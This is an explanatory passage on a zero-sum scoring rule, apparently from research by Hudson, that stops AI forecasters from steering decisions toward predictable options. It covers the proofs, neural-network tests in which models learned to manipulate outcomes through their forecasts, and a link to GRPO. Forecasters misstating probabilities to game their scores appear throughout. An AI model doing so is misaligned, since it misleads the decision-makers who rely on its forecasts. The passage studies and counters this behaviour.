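In Hudson's own solution, which needs no such judgement, two or more systems give forecasts for every option, and each receives its proper score minus the average score of the others. If an option is easy to predict, all their scores rise together and the differences don't change, so no system gains by steering the decision towards it.

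In the example with chances of 0.5 and 0.25, suppose the decision-maker goes by the most favourable forecast for each option. If one system understates the better option's chance of success, one honest rival is enough to keep that option in first place. If a system instead claims that the worse option has a 0.6 chance, the decision-maker chooses that option, and the system loses 0.12 on average under the Brier rule to a rival that honestly said 0.25. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision-maker takes its preferred option and all forecasts for that option are honest. Among rules that treat all options, outcomes and forecasters alike, only such zero-sum rules can achieve this.

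Hudson tested the idea with small neural networks in an artificial task with eight options and eight outcomes. To provoke steering, Hudson let the training gradient pass through the decision. With an ordinary logarithmic score, the networks became more accurate about the chosen options but less accurate overall, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving early. With the zero-sum score, both accuracy and results kept improving. Replacing the logarithmic score with the Brier score made no major difference.

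In another test, Hudson started with networks that had already learned to steer outcomes with their forecasts. Scoring two different forecasts from the same network against each other removed this behavior faster and more completely than training that ignored the network's influence.

The proofs assume that all the forecasters have the same information, and nobody has yet tested the method on a realistic task. The options must also be specific. If a professor asks only which restaurant to visit, the forecast can still influence what the professor orders, and thus how predictable the meal is. The decision-maker can handle a long list of detailed options by repeatedly comparing one half of the remaining options with the other half, which takes about ten rounds for a thousand options.

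GRPO without the division by the standard deviation has nearly the same form if every report in a group is scored against the same outcome. Suppose a forecasting service samples eight reports, publishes their average and scores all eight against what happens. Making the event more predictable raises all eight scores, and subtracting the group's mean removes most of that gain. Subtracting the mean does not remove the gain when each report has its own outcome, as when a judge reads each stated confidence separately.
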